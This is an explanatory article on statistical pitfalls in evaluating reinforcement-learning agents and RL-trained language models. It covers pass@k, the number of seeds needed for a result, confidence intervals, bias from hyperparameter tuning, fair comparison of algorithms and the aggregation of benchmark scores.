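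This substantially affects published claims. The original DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over a distribution-learning algorithm. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over plain dueling at 11%, and plain dueling comes out 15% ahead of a later reproduction of DrQ.

Korkmaz's theoretical explanation starts from a known result about regret for agents whose value estimates are weighted sums of d features. Leaving out constants and minor factors, regret over K episodes is

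d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures how badly the features fit the true values. The d√K part is the price of learning many weights, and it grows slowly. The part with I is the price of a representation that can never be quite right, and it grows with every episode.

For a small model with d = 5 and I = 0.05, the formula gives a regret of about 270 after 1,000 episodes and about 59,000 after 500,000. For a large model with d = 20 and I = 0.001, it gives about 640 and 16,000. The small model is therefore better at first and much worse later. The theorem concerns the hardest environments of a certain class and doesn't give exact results for neural networks on Atari, but it shows that both rankings can be correct.

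### pass@k and pass^k

A language model usually answers with some randomness, so it can fail a question on one attempt and solve it on the next. Two measures describe what happens over k independent attempts at the same task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

For a task that the model solves 70% of the time, with k = 5:

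pass@5 = 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998

pass^5 = 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The same agent can look almost perfect or quite unreliable depending on whether it is scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where a program can pick out the good attempt, such as code with thorough tests. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where every customer should get the right result.

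In practice, the true success rate, here 70%, is unknown and has to be estimated from n attempts. The standard unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds. For pass@k, it is the share with at least one success. With 7 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 0.083. Raising the observed 0.7 to the fifth power gives 0.168, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. The estimate of pass@5 is exactly 1, because any five of the ten attempts include a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating such results as certainty, since even ten successes in ten attempts do not prove that the model can't fail.

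Averages over many tasks also need care because success rates can differ between tasks. A model that always solves 70% of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 0.7 each. Real models fall between this case and one where all tasks are equally hard. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. If all 48 tasks had been equally hard for it, that pass@3 would imply a pass^3 of only about 0.01. So the model solves some tasks dependably and others almost never. Attempts may also be dependent on each other, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k then often departs from the simple power formula.

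### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k to argue about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead with k = 128 attempts.

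The curves can cross with as few as two problems. Suppose a base model solves each problem 10% of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Then pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@50 falls from over 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models find known solutions more often but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

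Later work supports part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right after training but had got wrong before it, when always choosing its most likely next word. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose pass@1 on competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words), about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. The substitutions changed the course of whole answers, which became nearly twice as long.

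In other experiments, trained models solved problems that seem to have been out of reach before training. In the controlled study *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model had practically no success on the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, but after training it solved them reliably within 16. Training a model to imitate its own successes worked faster at first but then levelled off. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved, so the total fell despite the gains. This fits the crossing curves of Yue and colleagues but contradicts their explanation that trained models stay within what the base model could already do.

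pass@k is a shaky instrument for settling the matter. At large k it rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached a perfect score given 8,192 attempts. Picking among 30 answers at random would already succeed 98.7% of the time with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions. On the school-level set, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25. They also used programming tasks, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests. In the other direction, 256 failures don't prove inability: a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

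The disagreement is partly over what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at simple steps until it can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. For anyone limited to a realistic number of attempts, this improvement is a new ability, although it can also be described as more frequent success.

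Ordinary training has trouble starting from such a low rate, because a problem on which every attempt fails gives no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore adds outside structure to get learning started. Yue and colleagues had treated the base model's pass@256 as a proxy for the most that training could achieve. But pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current policy. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out, it neither predicts nor limits how well the model can perform after more training.

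## How many training runs a result needs

The same code can produce a much better or worse agent with a different random seed, so an experimenter has to train several agents to score an algorithm. The number needed depends on how much the agents differ and on how small a difference the experimenter hopes to detect. Many comparisons need well over the three to ten runs that researchers have usually used.

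### Why identical code gives different agents

Patterson and colleagues divide the causes of variation between runs into nature, the random starting values of the network, and nurture, the experience that follows. That experience depends on random exploration and chance in the environment. Small differences can grow during training. An agent that happens to reach the goal in its first episode has a reward to learn from, while another copy may go thousands of steps without one.

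Fixing the random seed removes most of this chance, but not always all. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between executions. A different order can change how the totals are rounded, and training can magnify the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes a run from a seed. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), repeating a seed on a single laptop processor gave exactly the same network.

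Some researchers have proposed that everyone use the same fixed seeds. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this does not show how well an algorithm would do with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds might favour some algorithms.

### Variation between runs and between episodes

A single trained agent also scores differently from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated this variation from the variation between agents. They trained ten agents for each combination of three learning algorithms and five Atari games, and had every agent play 100 episodes.

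In one combination, all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, and someone who sampled only a few games from each might have mistaken luck for a difference between agents. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues pooled all the agents, which suggests that the agents really did differ. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C method formed two clusters, and the overall mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores.

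More episodes reduce one kind of variation and more runs reduce both. Suppose an algorithm's agents have true success rates with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a single episode, which either succeeds or fails, has a standard deviation of 0.5. With n agents and m episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

0.05² / n + 0.5² / (n × m).

If the experimenter runs one agent for 1,000 episodes, the average typically differs from the algorithm's true mean by 0.052. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten agents reduces the error to 0.022. Running one agent for a million episodes would only reduce it to 0.050.

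*WATERFALL* (2026), a system for generating and refining reward functions automatically, uses both remedies. It tests most agents for 1,000 episodes, which keeps the standard error of a success rate below about 1.6 percentage points, and still trains five or ten agents for each candidate reward function. It records behaviour for examination from the agent closest to the median score, because the best agent would give too favourable an impression.

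Reveron-Fonseca measured how much each kind of variation contributes in a small grid world, where an agent sees only the squares in front of it and has to pick up a red ball. He trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, in pairs that shared a seed, then tested every saved agent three more times. About ten pairs are enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the final success rate.

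A yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had learned the task would need about a hundred pairs. Chance in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variance in that measure. To pass, an agent had to score above a threshold on two consecutive tests, so luck in a single game could decide the result for an agent close to the threshold. More testing is the quicker way to reduce this noise, because retesting a run's saved agents took about a minute, while training took five or six.

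### Confidence intervals, tolerance intervals and the bootstrap

A 95% confidence interval for the mean is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. It is the right interval for someone who wants to know how good an algorithm is on average. If n runs have mean score M and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

M ± t × s / √n.

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten, and close to 1.96 for a thousand. With s = 0.05, the 95% confidence interval is M ± 0.124 for three runs and M ± 0.036 for ten. Many papers instead draw error bars of one standard error, s/√n, which are much narrower. With three runs and normally distributed scores, such a bar contains the true mean only 58% of the time.

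A tolerance interval helps someone who plans to train one agent and wants to know how well it might perform. It is a range of performance that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, covers a chosen share, such as 90%, of all the agents the algorithm could produce. With more runs, it approaches the true range for that share of agents rather than shrinking towards a single point, as a confidence interval does.

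A tolerance interval takes more data than a confidence interval for the mean. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, an experimenter needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the worst to the best covers at least 90% of agents. Patterson and colleagues plotted both intervals for DQN on Mountain Car. The estimate of the mean was already quite certain, while individual agents still differed widely.

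The formula with t assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. Given ten observed scores, a computer draws ten at random, putting each back before the next draw, and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these averages is a 95% confidence interval. The method treats the observed runs as the whole population, so if no observed run failed, none of the 10,000 samples contains a failure.

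### Rare bad runs

PuddleWorld is a small simulated task in which an agent has to find its way to a goal around puddles. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on it go very badly. The probability that ten runs include none of these is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

Suppose that 95% of runs score about 100 and the other 5% score about −500, so the true mean is about 70. A researcher who does ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing only good ones, and would then report an average of about 100 with a very narrow interval. Both the t interval and the bootstrap interval would miss the true mean, and the researcher couldn't tell from the data.

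For PuddleWorld, Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. Those numbers seem too low as a general rule. If an algorithm fails in 5% of runs, a set of 30 runs will include no failures 21% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The Bernstein interval, a more cautious method, contained the true mean after ten runs, but it is so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm could take 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

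Results from only a few runs are still imprecise in newer simulators. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits. On average, the 95% confidence interval was the mean plus or minus about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that.

On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, and their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. The hardest tasks still had margins of about 30% after 20 runs, because some agents never learned anything useful. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results. This was practical because their simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor. Hundreds of training runs took two weeks on one card, and they estimate that the same work would take close to a year on the older benchmark they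 compared it with.

In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model invents new learning algorithms. One was tested on Mountain Car with a 200-step limit, where a run either solves the task, for a return of about −130, or fails, for a return of exactly −200. The algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs, with two failures, and −144.9 over ten runs, also with two failures. If its true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain at least two failures.

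No run scores near −178.6, so the success rate is a better summary. Eight of ten runs succeed, compared with none of ten for the standard algorithm. This is strong evidence of an improvement, although eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

### One algorithm that looks like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means chance alone would produce such a large difference about once in 600 experiments.

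There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the two groups will differ greatly by luck. The demonstration proves that comparing five runs with five can mislead badly, but it doesn't measure how often. Henderson and colleagues cite papers from that time that averaged results over fewer than five runs, and others that reported only the best few of their runs.

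Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG and compared them using a bootstrap test and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Both tests should have given a false positive 5% of the time. With groups of five, the bootstrap test gave one about 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test slightly more than 5%. In one of their examples, both tests found a significant difference between two groups of five runs of identical code, with a p-value of 0.031.

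Colas and colleagues therefore advise against the bootstrap for fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's test. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default, and the t formula only if the scores look bell-shaped. Five runs are too few to judge the shape, so Welch's test is safer for small experiments. It still doesn't protect against a failure like PuddleWorld's if that failure is absent from the sample.

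### A formula for the number of runs

Suppose an experimenter trains n agents with each of two algorithms, and the scores for each algorithm have a standard deviation of s between runs. The difference between the two average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n). The experimenter will report a difference only if it exceeds z_a standard errors, where z_a = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%.

If the true difference is d, the observed difference will scatter around d. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, d has to lie a further z_b = 0.84 standard errors above it. So

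d = (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n),

and solving for n gives the number of runs per algorithm:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

For normalised scores with s = 0.05, this comes to:

| True difference d | Runs per algorithm | Runs in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 198 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, two versions of DDPG differed by 1,382 points on HalfCheetah after five runs each. They calculated that an experiment with five runs per version would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs per version would miss it 19% of the time. They then ran each version ten times and found a difference of about 1,600 points, with a p-value of 0.0037.

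The formula's weak point is s, which the experimenter must estimate from a pilot study. Colas and colleagues show that five pilot runs can easily give a value 40% too low. In their example, this leads the experimenter to plan for 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many researchers use for the whole experiment.

For paired runs, Reveron-Fonseca uses n = (z_a + z_b)² V / d², where V is the variance of the difference within a pair. Pairing saves runs when conditions that suit one algorithm also tend to suit the other. If the runs in a pair are independent, V equals 2s² and pairing saves no runs.

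No number of runs can show why a difference exists. Reveron-Fonseca's agents with memory beat those without by 25 percentage points. But an agent without memory came within 3.3 points of those with it when he gave it a larger network and told it how many steps had passed. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how much time had passed. The formula also assumes a single comparison between two fully specified algorithms, and tuning them or comparing many at once introduces further errors.

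### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. To test how reliable results from so few runs are, they used a smaller benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps each. They ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples of those runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported.

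Some published scores were far too high and others far too low. Published figures ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but DER was probably better. Researchers usually summarized scores by the median over games, because a few games with enormous scores can dominate a mean. Agarwal and colleagues found that medians needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an algorithm's true scores on three games are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so the true median is 0.2. If noise independently moves each of the first two scores up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the median is the higher of the two. It is 0.3 three times out of four and 0.1 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, while its average lead over a rival was only 0.08.

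Some published comparisons also mixed incompatible scores, a mistake that more runs would not have corrected. The published results for an algorithm called CURL were maximums over several evaluations, which are biased upwards in the same way as the score of a best checkpoint. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result, although CURL had been considered the better algorithm.

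Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for small samples. An experimenter pools the normalised scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this means averaging the middle 130 of 260 scores. A few extreme games can't dominate this average, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. Its confidence interval is computed with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each game. The intervals were about right with ten runs and too narrow with three.

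Patterson and colleagues object that discarding the lowest quarter of scores can hide an algorithm's worst behaviour. They saw some DQN agents fly off into space in a lunar landing task, and others learn to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. If 5% of runs on a task end like this, the interquartile mean for that task excludes them all.

They also report the designers' reply that the measure was meant to pool scores across many games, some almost trivial and others almost impossible. That is a good reason to discard extremes, but the measure can still hide failures. If 13 of 260 runs collapse, most of them will probably fall among the 65 lowest scores, which the interquartile mean discards, so it will barely change.

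A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored above τ. Collapsed runs remain visible as a drop at the low end. The curve crosses 50% at the median score, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean score.

The profiles of two algorithms can cross, so that neither is better at every score threshold. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN seemed to have more runs than Rainbow above twice the human reference score, but fewer above lower thresholds. An interquartile mean alone would not show the crossing.

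### Repeated tests of language models

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested several small models with reported gains in mathematics. A popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A single model's scores varied by 5 to 15 points across 20 tests that differed only in the seed for its random choice of words. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its score by up to 8 points, even when the scores were averaged over several seeds.

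Several of the models came from further training of one starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B. These are average scores over ten tests, with the standard deviation between tests:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

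The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. In the retest on AIME'24, Open-RS2 scored 2.6 points higher than the starting model, with a standard error of 2.9, which is no evidence of a gain. DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points higher, with a standard error of 2.6, and was also ahead on the following year's questions.

Reinforcement learning worked much better on base models than on R1-Distill, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. One base model's score rose from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH500, a larger and easier set of problems, and an improvement that large is clear without statistics.

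A ranking from a small test set can also change when the set grows. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a ranking on 36 samples that changed when the comparison was extended to 500.

The ten seeds in the table are for rerunning the test without retraining the model, like the 100 games that Clary and colleagues had each trained agent play. These repeated tests are good evidence that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from. Another training run is needed to learn whether the same method would produce another model as good.

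Several papers from 2026 report repeated training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. In testing, the model always picked its most likely next word, so any spread in the results had to come from training. That spread was roughly twice the error that papers usually quote, which covers only the sampling of test answers.

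In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement-learning runs of the same method differed by 4.0 points on one test and by at most 2.1 points on the others. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other language models, reports standard deviations across three training seeds. Most were between one and three points, but one was 6.9.

These differences are small compared with those in PuddleWorld or Mountain Car. One likely reason is that every run starts from the same pretrained network, so the seed affects little more than the order of the data and the starting values of a few added weights. But the estimates are rough. If scores are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of 1.6, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.

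Some improvements hold up when researchers repeat the training. *DAGent* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to do research on the web, with three seeds for each. The new method beat the old one with every seed on all three benchmarks, and the standard deviations for the paper's own system were below 1.6 points. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win with all three seeds on a given benchmark about one time in eight.

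## Comparing algorithms fairly

A researcher who trains enough agents can show that a difference between two algorithms isn't due to luck. To credit the difference to the algorithms, the researcher must also give both equally careful tuning, equally good code, the same version of the environment and the same amount of data. This is hard, partly because the person running the comparison has often invented one of the algorithms.

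### What has to be equal

PPO and TRPO are well-known learning algorithms. PPO's distinguishing feature, on paper, is clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the policy. The usual code for PPO also contains smaller tricks, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2024) describes an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues that tested clipping and the tricks separately on a simulated humanoid. PPO with the tricks but no clipping did far better than PPO with clipping but no tricks. A win for ordinary PPO over ordinary TRPO is therefore weak evidence that clipping helps.

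Two environments with the same name can still differ, for instance in whether losing a life ends an Atari episode. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that by default the Dopamine and Gymnasium libraries end the episode when the game ends, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it when a life is lost. When Castro trained DQN both ways, the choice had a large effect on its scores. The computer can also affect results, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found when they moved language models to a different cluster.

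The data budget matters because rankings can reverse with more training, as Korkmaz found on Atari. But a comparison at the same budget is still unfair if one algorithm is better tuned for it. Castro recalls that SimPLe's inventors reported beating Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with only 100,000 steps of experience. When other researchers tuned Rainbow properly for that budget, it significantly outperformed SimPLe.

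Patterson and colleagues deliberately construct an unfair comparison. They pretend to have invented an algorithm called DeepQ, which is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network, and compare it on a lunar landing task with a downloaded DQN program left at its default settings. DeepQ appears much better, but DQN's defaults came from a different environment, and DQN improves greatly once they retune it.

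At a minimum, they recommend trying the same number of settings for each algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and is tested at six values, a rival with two hyperparameters is tested at three values of one combined with two of the other. This still doesn't equalise effort, because inventors may have spent months learning what suits their own algorithm. Experimenters can compensate by using an environment on which the rival's inventors tuned their algorithm themselves, or by handicapping the new algorithm, for instance with a smaller network. If the new algorithm still wins, unequal effort is a less likely explanation.

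### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Tuning also inflates scores through maximisation bias. Suppose a researcher tries several settings and averages a few runs of each. Let μ_h be the true mean score of setting h, and M_h the average that the researcher observes. For any one setting g, the highest observed average is at least as high as M_g. Taking expected values on both sides gives

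E[max M_h] ≥ E[M_g] = μ_g.

This holds for every g, including the best one, so

E[max M_h] ≥ max μ_h.

The winning score is therefore too high on average, unless there is no noise or one setting is so far ahead that it always wins. The bias is easiest to see when the settings are all equally good. Suppose each has a true mean of 0.50, single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the researcher averages four runs per setting. The standard error is then 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, the best average will typically be:

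| Identical settings tried | Expected score of the best |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |

A researcher who tries 100 settings of a new algorithm and 10 of an old one would, on average, report a lead of about 0.05 for the new one even if every setting of both were equally good. Averaging more runs per setting reduces this bias, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

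The usual remedy is to try every setting with a few runs each, then rerun the best-scoring one with many new seeds. The researcher computes the reported score from only the second set of runs, so it is an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's performance.

The weakness is that the researcher may have chosen the wrong setting. Suppose one setting has a true mean of 0.52 and another 0.50. With four runs of each and the same noise as before, the worse one will come out ahead about 39% of the time. The researcher might then run the worse setting 100 more times and report 0.50 ± 0.02. This estimate is accurate for that setting, but it underestimates the best the algorithm can do, and the narrow interval doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which setting is best.

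Repeating the search many times would reveal that uncertainty, but 100 searches over 20 settings with 10 runs each would take 20,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose doing the 200 runs of a single search and resampling them by the bootstrap. Each time, the computer draws ten runs per setting with replacement and records the highest average. The spread of these maximums shows how much the result depends on which setting happened to win. But each maximum is still taken over noisy averages, so it would again be too high if the settings were identical. It is therefore safer to report a score from fresh runs of the chosen setting.

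Searching over settings may be impossible outside a simulator. An operator who wants an agent to control a data centre's cooling can't try dozens of step sizes on the real building. Patterson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no general equivalent of cross-validation, the standard way to choose a classifier's settings from its training data. A score after heavy tuning shows what an algorithm can achieve, but a user who can't tune it as heavily may get far less from it.

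### Paired comparisons

Some runs are harder than others, for instance because the agent starts in a bad place. If both algorithms start in the same place, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the luck they share. Wu identifies this with "blocking", a standard technique in the design of experiments.

If each algorithm's scores have standard deviation s, and the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

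2s²(1 − ρ).

The number of runs needed is proportional to this variance, so a correlation of 0.5 halves both. An experiment that needs 44 independent runs per algorithm would need 22 pairs. Patterson and colleagues compared DQN with another method, EQRC, on Mountain Car. The two learning curves were almost indistinguishable early in training, but a plot of the paired differences made the comparison clearer.

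Giving both programs the same seed is often not enough to create such pairs. Suppose a researcher adds an extra output to an agent's neural network and tests its effect in PuddleWorld, where each episode starts at a random position. The larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights. If the environment draws start positions from the same random number generator as the network, the two agents will start in different places. Separate generators for the agent and the environment avoid this. The agents' trajectories will still diverge once they choose different actions, so the correlation may be weak in long runs, and the researcher has to measure it.

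Wu recommends comparing pairs of algorithms that differ in only one modification. To test a new way of storing past experience, a researcher can add it to three existing algorithms and compare each with its original version. There is no need to compare the modified first algorithm with the unmodified third, because they differ in many other ways. Every additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With five comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction tests each comparison at the 1% level, which takes more runs.

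### The Soft Actor-Critic comparison, run again

Patterson and colleagues show how much these details can matter by redoing a well-known experiment. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions. They used five runs to compare it with an older method, DDPG, on several tasks, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Patterson and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah comparison with 30 runs.

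They began with the original SAC program and its published settings. SAC's average performance was lower than in the 2018 paper, and its runs varied more. They also found a possible bug in the software around DDPG. When a time limit cut an episode short, the program could treat the last state as a true ending with no further reward available, which would cause the agent to learn wrong values. They couldn't establish whether the bug had affected the original results.

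They then searched the SAC program for anything the paper had left out. Several of its examples had the agent act completely at random for the first 10,000 steps, to gather varied experience. When they added this phase, SAC's average closely matched the published one.

The spread between runs was still wider than in the paper. Other researchers had earlier found code in the library used for DDPG that tried many seeds and reported only the best. Patterson and colleagues imitated this by keeping the best five of their 30 runs, and got the closest match yet. That doesn't prove that the original team selected seeds, because the shaded bands in both papers ran from the worst run to the best, and more runs tend to widen such a band. For normally distributed scores, it is about 1.8 times as wide with 30 runs as with five.

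Finally, they gave DDPG settings that other researchers had tuned for it and a simpler kind of random noise for exploration. They ran both algorithms 30 times with the exploration phase and 30 times without. Without it, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC and probably better. Adding it significantly improved both algorithms. The unreported exploration phase and the untuned DDPG could account for much of SAC's clear lead on HalfCheetah in the 2018 result. The rerun covers only one task, so it doesn't show that DDPG is better in general.

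### Combining scores from many environments

Researchers usually test on many environments and combine the scores, which brings in two more choices that can decide the winner.

The method used to put scores on a common scale can change which algorithm ranks higher. Suppose algorithm X scores 10 on one game and 200 on another, while Y scores 20 and 100. If we divide each score by X's score on the same game, X averages 1 and Y averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so Y ranks higher. If we divide by Y's scores instead, X averages 1.25 and ranks higher.

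A comparison also depends on how much weight each environment gets. Even an equally weighted average depends on which games are included. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), the rankings of eight players on 15 of 57 Atari games were very different from the overall ranking.

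Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose Nash averaging, which sets each environment's weight through a game between two imaginary players. One player chooses a mixture of agents to get a high score, and the other chooses a mixture of environments to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own mixture. The environment player's mixture at that equilibrium supplies the weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

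For example, suppose algorithm X scores 1 on a maze and 0 on a shooting game, and algorithm Y does the reverse, so they tie. If someone adds a second maze that tests exactly the same skill, an equally weighted average puts X ahead by 2/3 to 1/3. Nash averaging gives each maze a quarter of the weight and the shooting game half, so X and Y still tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting the human player as one of the agents. The human tied for first place with the best programs, although those programs had seemed well above human level. The tie follows from the method, because all agents with any weight at equilibrium must have equal scores. But the result does show that no program in the data beat the human under the least favourable weighting of games. The data are old, and Castro reports that by 2025 agents could surpass human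 performance with under two hours of play.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that under Nash averaging, a handful of tasks can decide the result, and a user can't give extra weight to tasks that matter more. The method still needs scores on a common scale. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which agents are in the data and can jump after a small change in the scores. Nash averaging is a good way to check whether a win depends on a favourable list of games, but someone who knows what the agent is for should choose the weights to suit that purpose.

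### The argument against relying on benchmarks

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that better procedures can rescue the usual experiment, in which researchers rank a new algorithm against older ones on standard environments. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from a leading conference in 2022. Of these, 91% contained such a benchmark, and 35% contained an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works. Their argument runs as follows:

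1. To rank algorithms, a researcher needs confidence intervals that are both trustworthy and narrow enough to separate them.
2. This can take hundreds or thousands of runs for every algorithm on every environment.
3. Few researchers can afford that many, except on very small tasks.
4. Even a reliable ranking doesn't explain why one algorithm did better.
5. Benchmarks should therefore not be the only evidence for an algorithmic idea.

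The evidence on the number of runs comes from an experiment by Jordan and colleagues on eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments, such as Mountain Car and grid worlds. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each environment and treated the resulting scores as the true ones. They then drew 1,000 smaller samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair, and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true scores.

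With equal weights, the intervals failed too often when there were few runs. According to the paper's text, they became reliable only above 100 runs per pair, but a figure caption gives the threshold as 50. With game-theoretic weights, about 10 runs were enough, mainly because the intervals were so wide. Even with 100 runs, the average width was 0.15 for equal weights and 0.18 for game-theoretic weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm under game-theoretic weights could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was ahead everywhere.

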